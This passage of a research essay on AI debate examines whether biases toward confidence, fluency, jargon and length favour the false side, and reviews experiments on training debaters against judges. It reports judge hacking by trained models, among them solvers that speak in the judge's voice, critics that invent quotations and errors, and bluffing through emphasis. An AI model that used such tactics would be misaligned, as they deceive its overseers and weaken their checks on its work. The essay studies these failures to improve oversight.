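Researchers could begin the missing measurement with existing debates. A word limit hides any difference in how long the two sides would speak, but one side can still fit more claims into its words. In 2026, Carro and colleagues limited both debaters to 100 words a turn, assigned one of them the false statement, and published their data. Someone could count the separate factual claims in each speech and the share that the opponent answered. If false-side speeches contained more claims, and more of those went unanswered, that would support the argument about how many words each side needs. The debaters in that study weren't trained to debate,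 though, and a model that has never been rewarded for inventing claims may not yet invent many.

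## Can the false side make more use of a preference for confidence or fluency?

A word limit can hold both debaters to the same length, but it doesn't stop an untruthful debater from claiming more certainty than it has.

### What calibration costs a truthful debater

A speaker is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The table below uses the earlier judge, who adds β = 0.5 for every ten percentage points of claimed confidence, and a false side that always claims 100%. In the third column, the evidence edge stays at 1. In the last column, the evidence is weaker when the debater is less sure, so the edge falls steadily from 1 at full confidence to 0 at 50%.

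| True side's honest confidence | False side's lead (points) | True side wins, constant edge | True side wins, shrinking edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 30 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The handicap disappears in the first row, where the true side is rightly certain and can say so. In the last row, with the shrinking edge, the true side wins 14% of the time, but it would win 55% if both sides claimed the same confidence.

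Oversight matters most on hard questions, but a question can be hard for the judge, for the debaters or for both. A debater that has found a proof may be certain of an answer the judge could never have reached, and stating its real confidence then puts it at no disadvantage. The lower rows describe questions on which even a debater more capable than the judge is unsure, such as how a new policy will turn out in ten years. As debaters improve, they will be sure of more answers, so the handicap should affect fewer questions.

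When an experimenter assigns the sides, the true side wins less often on average than the table suggests. If a calibrated model thinks answer A is 70% likely, B is true in about 30% of such cases, and a truthful defender of B must then report only 30% confidence in the true answer. With a constant edge of 1 and an opponent who always claims certainty, the true side wins 38% of debates when A is true and 8% when B is true, or 29% overall.

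A truthful debater can still sound confident about some claims, because it states its confidence in each one separately. If it is only 70% sure that a suspect is guilty but certain that the suspect's car was at the scene, it can state the second claim without hedging. This helps if the judge responds to the tone of the whole speech, but much less if the judge looks mainly at how sure each debater is of its answer.

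### Do judges punish hedging?

In an older study of human raters, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They also checked a sample themselves, and found that the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more confident.

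*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested AI judges by showing them a right and a wrong response to the same instruction and varying the wording of each. A response could be plain, hedged ("I'm not sure, but") or emphatic ("very confidently"). These are the accuracies of two of the five judges:

| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
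| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 93.1% |
| Emphatic | Emphatic | 78.6% | 92.8% |
| Emphatic | Hedged | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Hedged | Emphatic | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| Emphatic | Plain | 67.4% | 90.9% |

The first three rows are close to a direct test of the cancellation argument. Accuracy barely changed when both responses had the same tone. Hedging both responses changed 22% of Llama's individual verdicts, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

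In the fourth and fifth rows, the tones differ. Fitting the logistic model to these rows gives Llama an evidence edge of about 1.1 and a tone effect of about 1.0, so an unfavourable difference in tone removed nearly all of its ability to pick the right response. For GPT-4o, the evidence edge is about 2.6 and the tone effect is about 0.3.

Both judges preferred a plain response to an emphatic one, so a bluffer should leave out "undoubtedly" and just state its answer. A truthful debater who is certain can do the same. A truthful debater is at a disadvantage when it is uncertain and has to hedge, and adding emphasis elsewhere in the speech probably won't make up for that.

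In a separate test, the judges marked answers to factual questions with the reference answer in front of them. GPT-4o still showed this bias, accepting 92.7% of one model's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Human raters with the same reference answers did not; they were about 87% accurate whatever the wording. A debate judge has no reference answer, so the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study are the better comparison.

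Reward models, which score answers during training, have a similar preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a confidence score of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 to otherwise identical responses. The models they tested favoured the higher score whether the response was good or bad. Newer models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

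Results for more recent judges vary widely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, toned down the better of two responses and made the worse one more assertive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reversed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, while Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, reversed 68.4%. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired hedged right answers with assertive wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, chose it 92.4% and 92.8% of the time.

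Those high scores are encouraging, but they don't show that the judges ignored tone. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark about common misconceptions, so the judges probably knew most of the answers. Yin and colleagues also don't report the judges' accuracy without the added tone. If Claude would otherwise have been right 99.5% of the time, its drop to 99.0% is a loss of 0.7 in log-odds. The same loss would take a judge with an evidence edge of 0.2 from 55% accuracy to 38%.

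A judge that penalises false claims but not vague ones encourages hedging instead of confidence. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images that includes a safeguard against this. It allows each caption a quota of words such as "possibly" and "appears", which grows with the caption's length, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one over the quota. If a debate judge rewarded hedging, an untruthful debater could hedge as much as the judge liked, while a truthful one would be at a disadvantage whenever it was certain, because it can't pretend to have doubts.

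### Models that are sincerely overconfident

The calibration handicap depends on a truthful debater expressing confidence that matches its accuracy. Many language models don't do this, even when nobody has asked them to bluff. Much of the evidence comes from cooperative debates, in which several models discuss a question and revise their answers, and no judge rewards one at another's expense.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model, Ministral, reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 on a set of hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4% right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models were right about 58% of the time when they were at least 90% confident, slightly less often than when they were 60 to 70% confident. Discussion can make overconfidence worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose by 10.5 points, to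 near 90%, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

Models like these can sincerely claim near-certainty for either answer, so the calibration handicap hardly affects them. The handicap would begin to matter if developers fixed the overconfidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models to state higher confidence when they are right and lower confidence when they are wrong. If only one debater stated its confidence this way and the judge still penalised hedges, that debater would lose debates it used to win.

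Pressure to please the judge worsens calibration. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training on human preferences, and the trained models reported high confidence much more consistently. In a debate, the same pressure would probably push both sides to bluff.

Experiments with actual disagreements provide little evidence about which side confidence helps. Agarwal and Khanna, for instance, didn't have anyone argue forcefully for the truth. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests from case studies that agents with a dominant tone can lead a group of AI judges to accept fallacious arguments. That is plausible, but a few transcripts can't show how often it happens.

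Confidence doesn't always prevail, either. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, even when the right minority had started out more confident. So something other than confidence was helping the wrong answers.

### When confidence backfires

Research on witnesses suggests that bluffing will sometimes fail. Tenney and colleagues, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In one of the experiments, as described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants read testimony about a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities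 earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think that people trust confidence only when they have no better information, and that once people see how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they rely on that instead. Some judges may be unable to do this. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but five- and six-year-olds didn't.

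Small language models can at least use a source's track record when given one. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three models read an argument along with a description of its source. A good record on similar questions moved all three more than a professor's title did. They also trusted a professor with a poor record less than a source with no description.

A debate judge rarely gets this kind of information. In the witness experiment, participants learned of the errors as established facts. In a debate, the opponent alleges an error, the accused debater can deny it, and the judge has to decide between them with the same limited understanding that made it rely on tone. Remembering earlier debates wouldn't help the judge much under self-play, because the same network defends the truth in one debate and a falsehood in the next, so both sides have the same record.

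That leaves the errors a judge can catch within one debate. Suppose a debater claims to be certain of ten minor facts, and the judge can check all of them. A single mistake shows that its certainty is unreliable, whereas a debater who called each fact 70% likely should get about three wrong, so three mistakes wouldn't count against it. This test is useful, but a careful liar can pass it by stating its real confidence about everything the judge can check and bluffing only about the answer. On the questions debate is meant for, the judge may never find out whether the answer was right.

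Exposure therefore restrains bluffing best when the dispute depends on facts the judge can check. It probably restrains it least when the evidence leaves even a strong debater unsure, which is also when the calibration handicap is largest.

### Simple stories and awkward facts

The best argument that fluency favours the false side is that a liar can make an invented account simple and coherent, while a true account has to fit facts that may be untidy. This advantage comes from the story a debater tells rather than how smoothly it writes.

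Suppose a warehouse has burned down, and the debaters disagree about whether a faulty heater or the night guard caused the fire. In one version of the case, the guard did it, although he had no obvious motive and had an alibi for most of the night. The warehouse also contained an old heater with a frayed cord. The false side only has to blame the cord, but the true side has to address the alibi and the missing motive, and may not be able to explain either.

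In another version, the heater did start the fire. The scorch marks spread out from it, and a camera shows the guard asleep in his hut. The truth is the simpler story in this case. The false side has to explain how a sleeping man started a fire at the heater. Anything it invents, such as a timer or an accomplice, complicates its account and gives its opponent more to attack. A judge who likes a simple, coherent story will be right more often in this version than one who doesn't.

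A preference for simple stories helps whichever side has the simpler one. In the hard questions people bring to debate, that is probably the false side more often than the true side, because judges can often get the answer right without help when the true story is simpler.

The first version also favors the false side less than it seems to. A truthful debater doesn't have to volunteer the alibi, so its opening speech can be as tidy as its opponent's. But if the opponent brings up the alibi, a truthful debater who can't explain it has to admit that, while a liar in the same position could make up an explanation. Much of the supposed advantage in fluency is therefore the calibration handicap again, since having to say "I don't know" hurts the truthful debater.

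Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information, and have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is familiar or easy to read. Most of those experiments use isolated statements, with no opponent to point out what a fluent account leaves out, so the effect could be weaker in a debate.

Clarity and tone also affect AI judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. In one test, the models compared two answers, both meant to be correct and complete, but one clearer than the other. A typical model chose the clearer answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when that answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

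Preferring the clearer of two correct answers is sensible, so this preference doesn't show that a judge would choose a clear falsehood over a clumsily worded truth. The effect of emotional tone is more worrying because it reversed a judgement that the models had found easy. But it doesn't obviously favour either side, since both debaters can keep their speeches calm.

### Technical language

Jargon is usually harder to read than plain words, so if it persuades, it probably does so by making the speaker sound expert. The evidence that it persuades people is thin. Hosking and colleagues also told their models to write in either simple or complex language. Raters tended to rate more complex text higher for quality (a correlation of 0.53), but complexity didn't significantly change how many factual errors they reported. The researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the complex text,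 so trusting it slightly more would have been reasonable. Liu and colleagues' estimate for jargon in detective debates was too imprecise to show whether jargon persuades.

AI judges can be much more susceptible. Yin and colleagues added invented citations, references to institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. All three did far better when the wrong answer merely sounded confident and the right one hedged, so false authority seems to mislead them more than a confident tone does.

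But that test combines fabricated citations with jargon. A truthful debater can use as much jargon as its opponent, but it can't invent a study. The false side therefore has a real advantage only if the citations caused most of the effect, and only until an opponent or an automated check exposes them.

Zhou and colleagues tested authority and technical detail more separately. They added citations or appeals to authority to one set of worse responses, and figures and technical terms to another. The effects were of similar size in most judges. Each change reversed 5.6% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and about 10% of DeepSeek-R1's. Auto-J-13B, a model trained for judging, was an exception. Authority reversed 42.4% of its correct verdicts, while figures and technical terms reversed 75.1%. False citations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a truthful debater can't invent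 figures either.

Even if both sides use jargon equally, it may favour the false side when the judge can't follow it. Like padding, jargon can hide the evidence, which hurts the side the evidence supports. The true side can explain its case in plain words instead, but it then loses any credit the judge gives for sounding expert.

The case that the false side benefits more is stronger for confidence than for fluency, because a truthful debater can't claim more confidence than it has. The false side gains from a preference for confidence when it bluffs against a truthful, calibrated opponent who is unsure of the answer, and the judge penalises hedging and can't expose the bluff. A preference for fluency helps the false side mainly when the truth is harder to explain smoothly and its defender has to admit gaps that a liar would fill.

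## What debaters do when optimized against a judge

In early experiments, optimizing debaters generally made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make their debaters more persuasive, and judges reached more correct verdicts as the debaters got better at winning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters still helped, though less. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters through self-play instead of filtering their speeches, and accuracy rose again. An earlier attempt at Anthropic to train debaters had produced no significant gain.

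These results count against the argument that optimization favours falsehood. One debater defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and both received the same optimization. The judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the debater defending the right answer. Accuracy rose as the debaters improved, so optimization must have helped that debater more.

The tasks also favoured the true side, though. Khan and colleagues, like Arnesen, Rein and Michael, asked about stories that only the debaters could read, so debaters won partly by telling the judge what the story said. Verified quotations favoured the true side in Khan and colleagues' debates, so optimization that finds better quotations should help that side more, whatever the judge thinks of style. Khan and colleagues' word limit also left the false side little chance to win by writing more. The rise in accuracy is a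 net result, so the true side's gains in evidence may have hidden a smaller gain in style on the false side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 results were more mixed on tasks without hidden texts.

### A solver and a critic learn mathematics

Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text in their 2026 experiment. The solver and critic were of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose answers a program can check. Except in one comparison run, they used the correct answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

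The critic's reward was highest when the judge rejected every solution, so the critic argues for the true side when the solution is wrong and the false side when the solution is right. The solver has more freedom because it chooses which answer to defend.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against the same judge without a critic. The solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge or the critic. Asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, the solver answered 128, added that the critic "can't find flaws" and predicted an "easy win". The judge accepted this answer, although the correct one is 704. The judge also became more careless during training, as its written assessments shrank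 from about 3,000 words to 500.

A critic with a word limit prevented most of this.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. The peaks differ by only two points. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak, which is a bigger advantage because developers can't tell when to stop training on questions without known answers. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, but the last row comes from a single run.

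The word limit was essential to this result. In preliminary runs without one, the verbose critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. So the experiment supports debate only when the critic is restrained.

### What the critic learned

The critic was usually prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. But training rewarded it for winning, and by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack.

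The same pressure had the opposite effect in another experiment, where Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though one solution revealed the instruction with the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with the normal prompt. The difference probably arises because a solver can earn the reward by switching to the right answer, while a critic facing a correct solution has to attack it or give up the reward.

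Two of the published critiques illustrate that the critic's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In both, the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the prompt. One critique is correct, because the solver based its answer on a value that the problem's conditions rule out. In the other, the critic invents a contradiction in a correct solution to a logarithm problem. The judge worked through the algebra in both cases and reached the right verdict.

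That judge could reason at length, but Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened one, which had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its verdict. Against this judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and added bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. When the critic had a valid objection, it was nearly always that the solver had copied something incorrectly.

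Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, and the solver's accuracy rose almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. In its replies, the solver also began using bold type and capitals and accusing the critic of misconduct. Both sides then used the same theatrical style, as the cancellation argument predicts when a style is available to both. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from this match in style, because the reply also let the solver correct the critic's false claims.

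Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest, because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best case available, even by lying. They admit that the actual critics fell short of this ideal and made many "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". Training with such a critic can work if bluffs seldom change which solutions earn the most reward.

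### A critic paid to tell the truth

Kenton and colleagues also froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. One version was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do it reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend good solutions as well as attack bad ones, and it improved only slowly. The model could evidently tell good solutions from bad but had trouble conveying this to the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

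The experiment can't show whether this result arose because the truth is harder to argue for than a lie, since nobody trained a third critic whose reward depended on the judge reaching the wrong verdict. If the judge is simply hard to persuade either way, that critic would also have progressed slowly. Kenton and colleagues did prompt some critics to mislead the judge, and the weakened judge believed the arithmetic errors these critics made up. But those critics were still rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, whether the solution was right or wrong.

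### A bias towards the critic

A critic who wins nearly every debate can make a judge look biased towards falsehood when it is really biased towards critics. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right and the critic always wins. The judge then makes 75 errors, all on correct solutions, so the errors are truth-correlated. If the solver instead gets only 25 problems right, the same critic and judge produce 75 correct verdicts, although the critic is no more honest.

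A milder bias has the same effect. The judge in the last column of the table below has an evidence edge of 1 and gives the critic a bonus of 1 in log-odds. It accepts half of the correct solutions and rejects 88% of the wrong ones.

| Solutions that are correct | Verdicts right if the critic always wins | Verdicts right if the judge gives the critic a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
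| 25% | 75% | 79% |

Without the bonus, the judge would be right 73% of the time in every row. The bonus therefore makes verdicts more accurate when most solutions are wrong and less accurate when most are right. Judge accuracy can therefore fall during training simply because the solver improves and moves from the bottom row to the top one.

The critic can have an advantage without lying, because it speaks second and can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will stand up to any attack. In the basic format the solver also can't reply. These advantages help a critic with a valid objection as much as one that is bluffing. Some bias towards the critic may even be useful, since it forces the solver to be very convincing.

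Under the narrower argument about unequal exploitation, extra length should help the critic more when it attacks a correct solution than when it attacks a wrong one. To test this, an experimenter has to sort the debates by whether the solution was correct. Suppose that, with a word limit, the judge rejects 27% of correct solutions and 73% of wrong ones, and that without the limit it rejects 50% and 88%. Both changes are about one unit of log-odds, so the extra words were equally persuasive in both cases, even though the rejection rate rose by 23 percentage points for correct solutions and 15 for wrong ones. If lying made length more useful, the rates without the limit might instead be 62% and 82%, a gain of about 1.5 units against correct solutions and 0.5 against wrong ones.

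Kenton and colleagues don't report these rates. They track the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the verdicts match the truth. Because it combines both kinds of error in one number, a drop can show that the judge is getting worse but not which side gains. Their runs without a word limit are good evidence that the judge liked long critiques and that training exploited this, but no evidence that false critiques gained more from length than true ones. The transcripts of those runs would probably settle whether they did.

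### Better solutions from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a more worrying result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and argued over the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. In the shorter format, the critic replied once to a solution. The longer format added a reply from the solver and a final response from the critic.

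With the weaker judge, debate raised the solver's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training on the correct answers. In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the critic's harsh attacks led the judge to reject correct solutions. Sometimes the critic agreed that a solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. With the stronger judge, the same decline was slower and less extreme.

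The solver kept improving even as the judge became less likely to accept its solutions, probably because training compares attempts with each other. For each problem the model makes eight attempts, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the eight. A critic that lowers all eight scores by a similar amount doesn't change which attempts are above average. The judge in the last table, for example, accepts 50% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. That 38-point gap is not much smaller than the 46 points it would be without the critic's bonus, so training still favors correct solutions.

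This protection is limited, because raising the critic's bonus from 1 to 4 makes the judge accept only about 5% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. The solver then has very little to learn from. This could explain why accuracy held up for Wells and colleagues but collapsed when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, though neither group tested it.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate reduces judge hacking, while Wells and colleagues saw it get worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its dataset, and Wells and colleagues had held it back by allowing it only 768 tokens of reasoning. A bias towards the critic also does more harm when starting accuracy is high, for the reason in the table. The debate rules may matter just as much, because Wells and colleagues let critics use up to 768 tokens per speech,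 several times Kenton and colleagues' 150-word limit.

Both groups consider their results preliminary. Wells and colleagues plotted one run for each setting and had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone solver. Their plots show how often the judge rejected correct solutions, but the argument also depends on how much its rejection of wrong solutions rose at the same time. Their critic hacked the judge, but it used the same attack on every solution, so it might have gained just as much when the solution was wrong.

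Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a related failure in prover–estimator games, a version of debate in which one agent makes claims and another assigns them probabilities. Their trained agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. This is more evidence that trained agents find the weaknesses of whoever judges them, but the paper also doesn't compare the gains from true and false claims.

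### Keeping the best of many attempts

Best-of-N makes the comparison easier because an experimenter can optimize each player separately. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The group could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the best of 2, 10 or 20 attempts and the critic did the same or didn't optimize.

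The 28 problems came from three sources. Some asked for computer programs, some for the rule behind a visual puzzle, and some for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sonnet solved each problem between 5% and 60% of the time, which left room to improve.

When there was no critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best favoured wrong programs and proofs. As the solver chose from more attempts, its solutions won more often but were correct less often. On the puzzles, the same selection against the same judge favoured correct answers, raising accuracy by about 20 points.

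When a critic was added, the result reversed for programs and proofs, with selection now making the solver more accurate. Letting the solver reply helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs. To check whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, Arcadia Alignment gave a lone solver the same number of extra tokens for thinking. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs.

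Optimizing the critic made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. Accuracy should have dropped if stronger critics had become much better at getting correct solutions rejected than wrong ones, so this is mild evidence against that worry. But with so few problems, the estimates are noisy, and an effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The programming problems suggest how a stronger critic can help. On five of the ten problems, the best critiques gave an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In a weak critique, the critic tried a small case and agreed with the formula's answer of 6, which left the solver with a 59% chance of winning. In the strongest critique, the critic tried the same case, got 4 and declared the formula wrong, which cut the solver's chance to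 zero.

The right answer is 5. The network is a line of three points with the walker starting in the middle, so it takes one move to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other. The winning critique was right that the formula was wrong, but its own calculation was wrong too. The judge gave full credit for a precise-looking number that it had apparently not checked. A critic could present an equally precise and equally wrong number against a correct program, much as Kenton and colleagues' critics did to their weakened judge.

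### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimized one. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without any critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver.

Best-of-N and training probably differ in what they can discover. Best-of-N treats each problem separately and can only pick from what the model already tends to write. In training, a trick that works on one problem carries over to the next, so a solver has time to learn the patterns in a fixed critic's judgments.

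Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests that judge hacking generalizes especially well. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the skill of solving them carried over less well to new problems, but the skill of pleasing the judge still carried over easily. A confident tone sways a judge in much the same way on every question, whereas a model has to learn each piece of mathematics. Best-of-N experiments may therefore understate how much debaters would come to rely on style. They could also miss a difference between the two sides that appears only after many rounds of training.

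### Self-play without an opponent

The clearest comparison between true and false answers comes from an experiment without debate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments of its answers to school arithmetic problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it towards an answer it had accepted and away from one it had rejected. The model's reasoning was switched off, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to study.

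After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the judge became no more lenient, so the rise in acceptance came from training on the judge's verdicts.

Zhou also had other models judge the answers from before and after training. The paper gives each judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers and the difference between its rates for right and wrong answers. Adding the two gives the rate for right answers.

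| Judge | Right answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 96.4%, 96.5% | 65.1%, 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6%, 93.1% | 56.9%, 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.1%, 96.9% | 76.4%, 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0%, 65.0% | 48.0%, 56.8% |

The same training made wrong answers much more convincing without making right answers more convincing. For most judges, this is partly because acceptance of right answers had little room to rise. Llama, however, accepted only three quarters of right answers at the start, which left plenty of room. Its acceptance of them still fell by ten points, while its acceptance of wrong answers rose by nearly nine.

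This is the kind of asymmetry the argument predicts, but length doesn't seem to have caused it. The wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average, and they were tidy but had faulty arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the answers did get longer in the runs where hacking appeared. But hacking appeared in only three of the five runs, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

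A more likely cause is that each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that can't find the right answer can still move from an obviously wrong answer to a plausible one. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the liar similarly did better when it didn't have to name its false digit in advance. A debater that can choose which false answer to defend has an advantage even if both sides write at the same length and in the same tone.

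The effect was large only because the model was usually wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84% before training, and afterwards the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the acceptance rate wasn't inflated. A judge's acceptance rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

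Zhou got a similar result from best-of-N on programming problems. Choosing the judge's favourite out of 16 programs widened the gap between the judge's approval and the true success rate from 20 points to 59, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, selection without a critic lowered accuracy on programs. The two experiments used different models and problems, but selecting for the judge's approval didn't lead to much better code in either.

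Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the arithmetic problems when allowed to reason, so its failure as a judge was not due to a lack of ability. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%. Without that step, it had been relying on the answer it was shown. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, where it would have no answer of its own to compare.

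Zhou's model also had no opponent to point out its mistakes. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment, a critic caught many errors that a judge alone had accepted, and a critic might have caught these too. Zhou measured how much false answers can gain when nobody argues against them, and they would probably gain no more than that in a debate with a competent critic.

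## Ways to stop a bias from favouring one side

A critic can catch false answers but can also exploit the judge, so developers who train debaters need other protections too. In the logistic model, the true side's log-odds of winning are e + β(s_T − s_F). A developer can therefore narrow the style gap (s_T − s_F), reduce the judge's sensitivity to style (β), or strengthen the evidence edge (e). In the earlier debate, where the false side writes 300 more words, e = 1 and β = 0.5 per hundred words, so the true side wins 38% of the time. Halving either the gap or β raises that to 56%, and doubling e raises it to 62%. Halving β helps even more if debaters choose how much to write, because it also gives them less reason to pad.

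### Word limits

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, but did not limit the solver's solution. The prompt stated the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess.

A soft penalty like this works only if it outweighs what a debater gains from the extra words. In the logistic model, a hundred extra words can raise a debater's chance of winning by at most β/4, because the curve is steepest at even odds, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. If β is 0.5, a penalty of 0.125 per hundred words is enough to remove any benefit from going over the limit. If β is 2, the penalty has to be 0.5, so a developer who switches to a more biased judge may have to raise the penalty.

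Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three word limits. With 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, so this judge may not have coped with much longer critiques.

Kenton and colleagues point out that length limits may also leave a critic without room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. In the model, closing a 300-word gap is worth 1.5 in log-odds when β is 0.5, so the limit helps unless it lowers the evidence edge by more than that. When β is 0.1, closing the same gap is worth only 0.3, and losing one good explanation could easily lower the edge by more. Judges with weaker biases should therefore get longer speeches.

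Restricting one style can also make others more rewarding. If a debater wins with probability P, using slightly more of any style raises P in proportion to P(1 − P). This product is 0.09 for a verbose critic who wins 90% of debates. If a word limit lowers the critic's win rate to 50%, the product rises to 0.25, so adding bold type or a harsher tone helps the critic almost three times as much as before.

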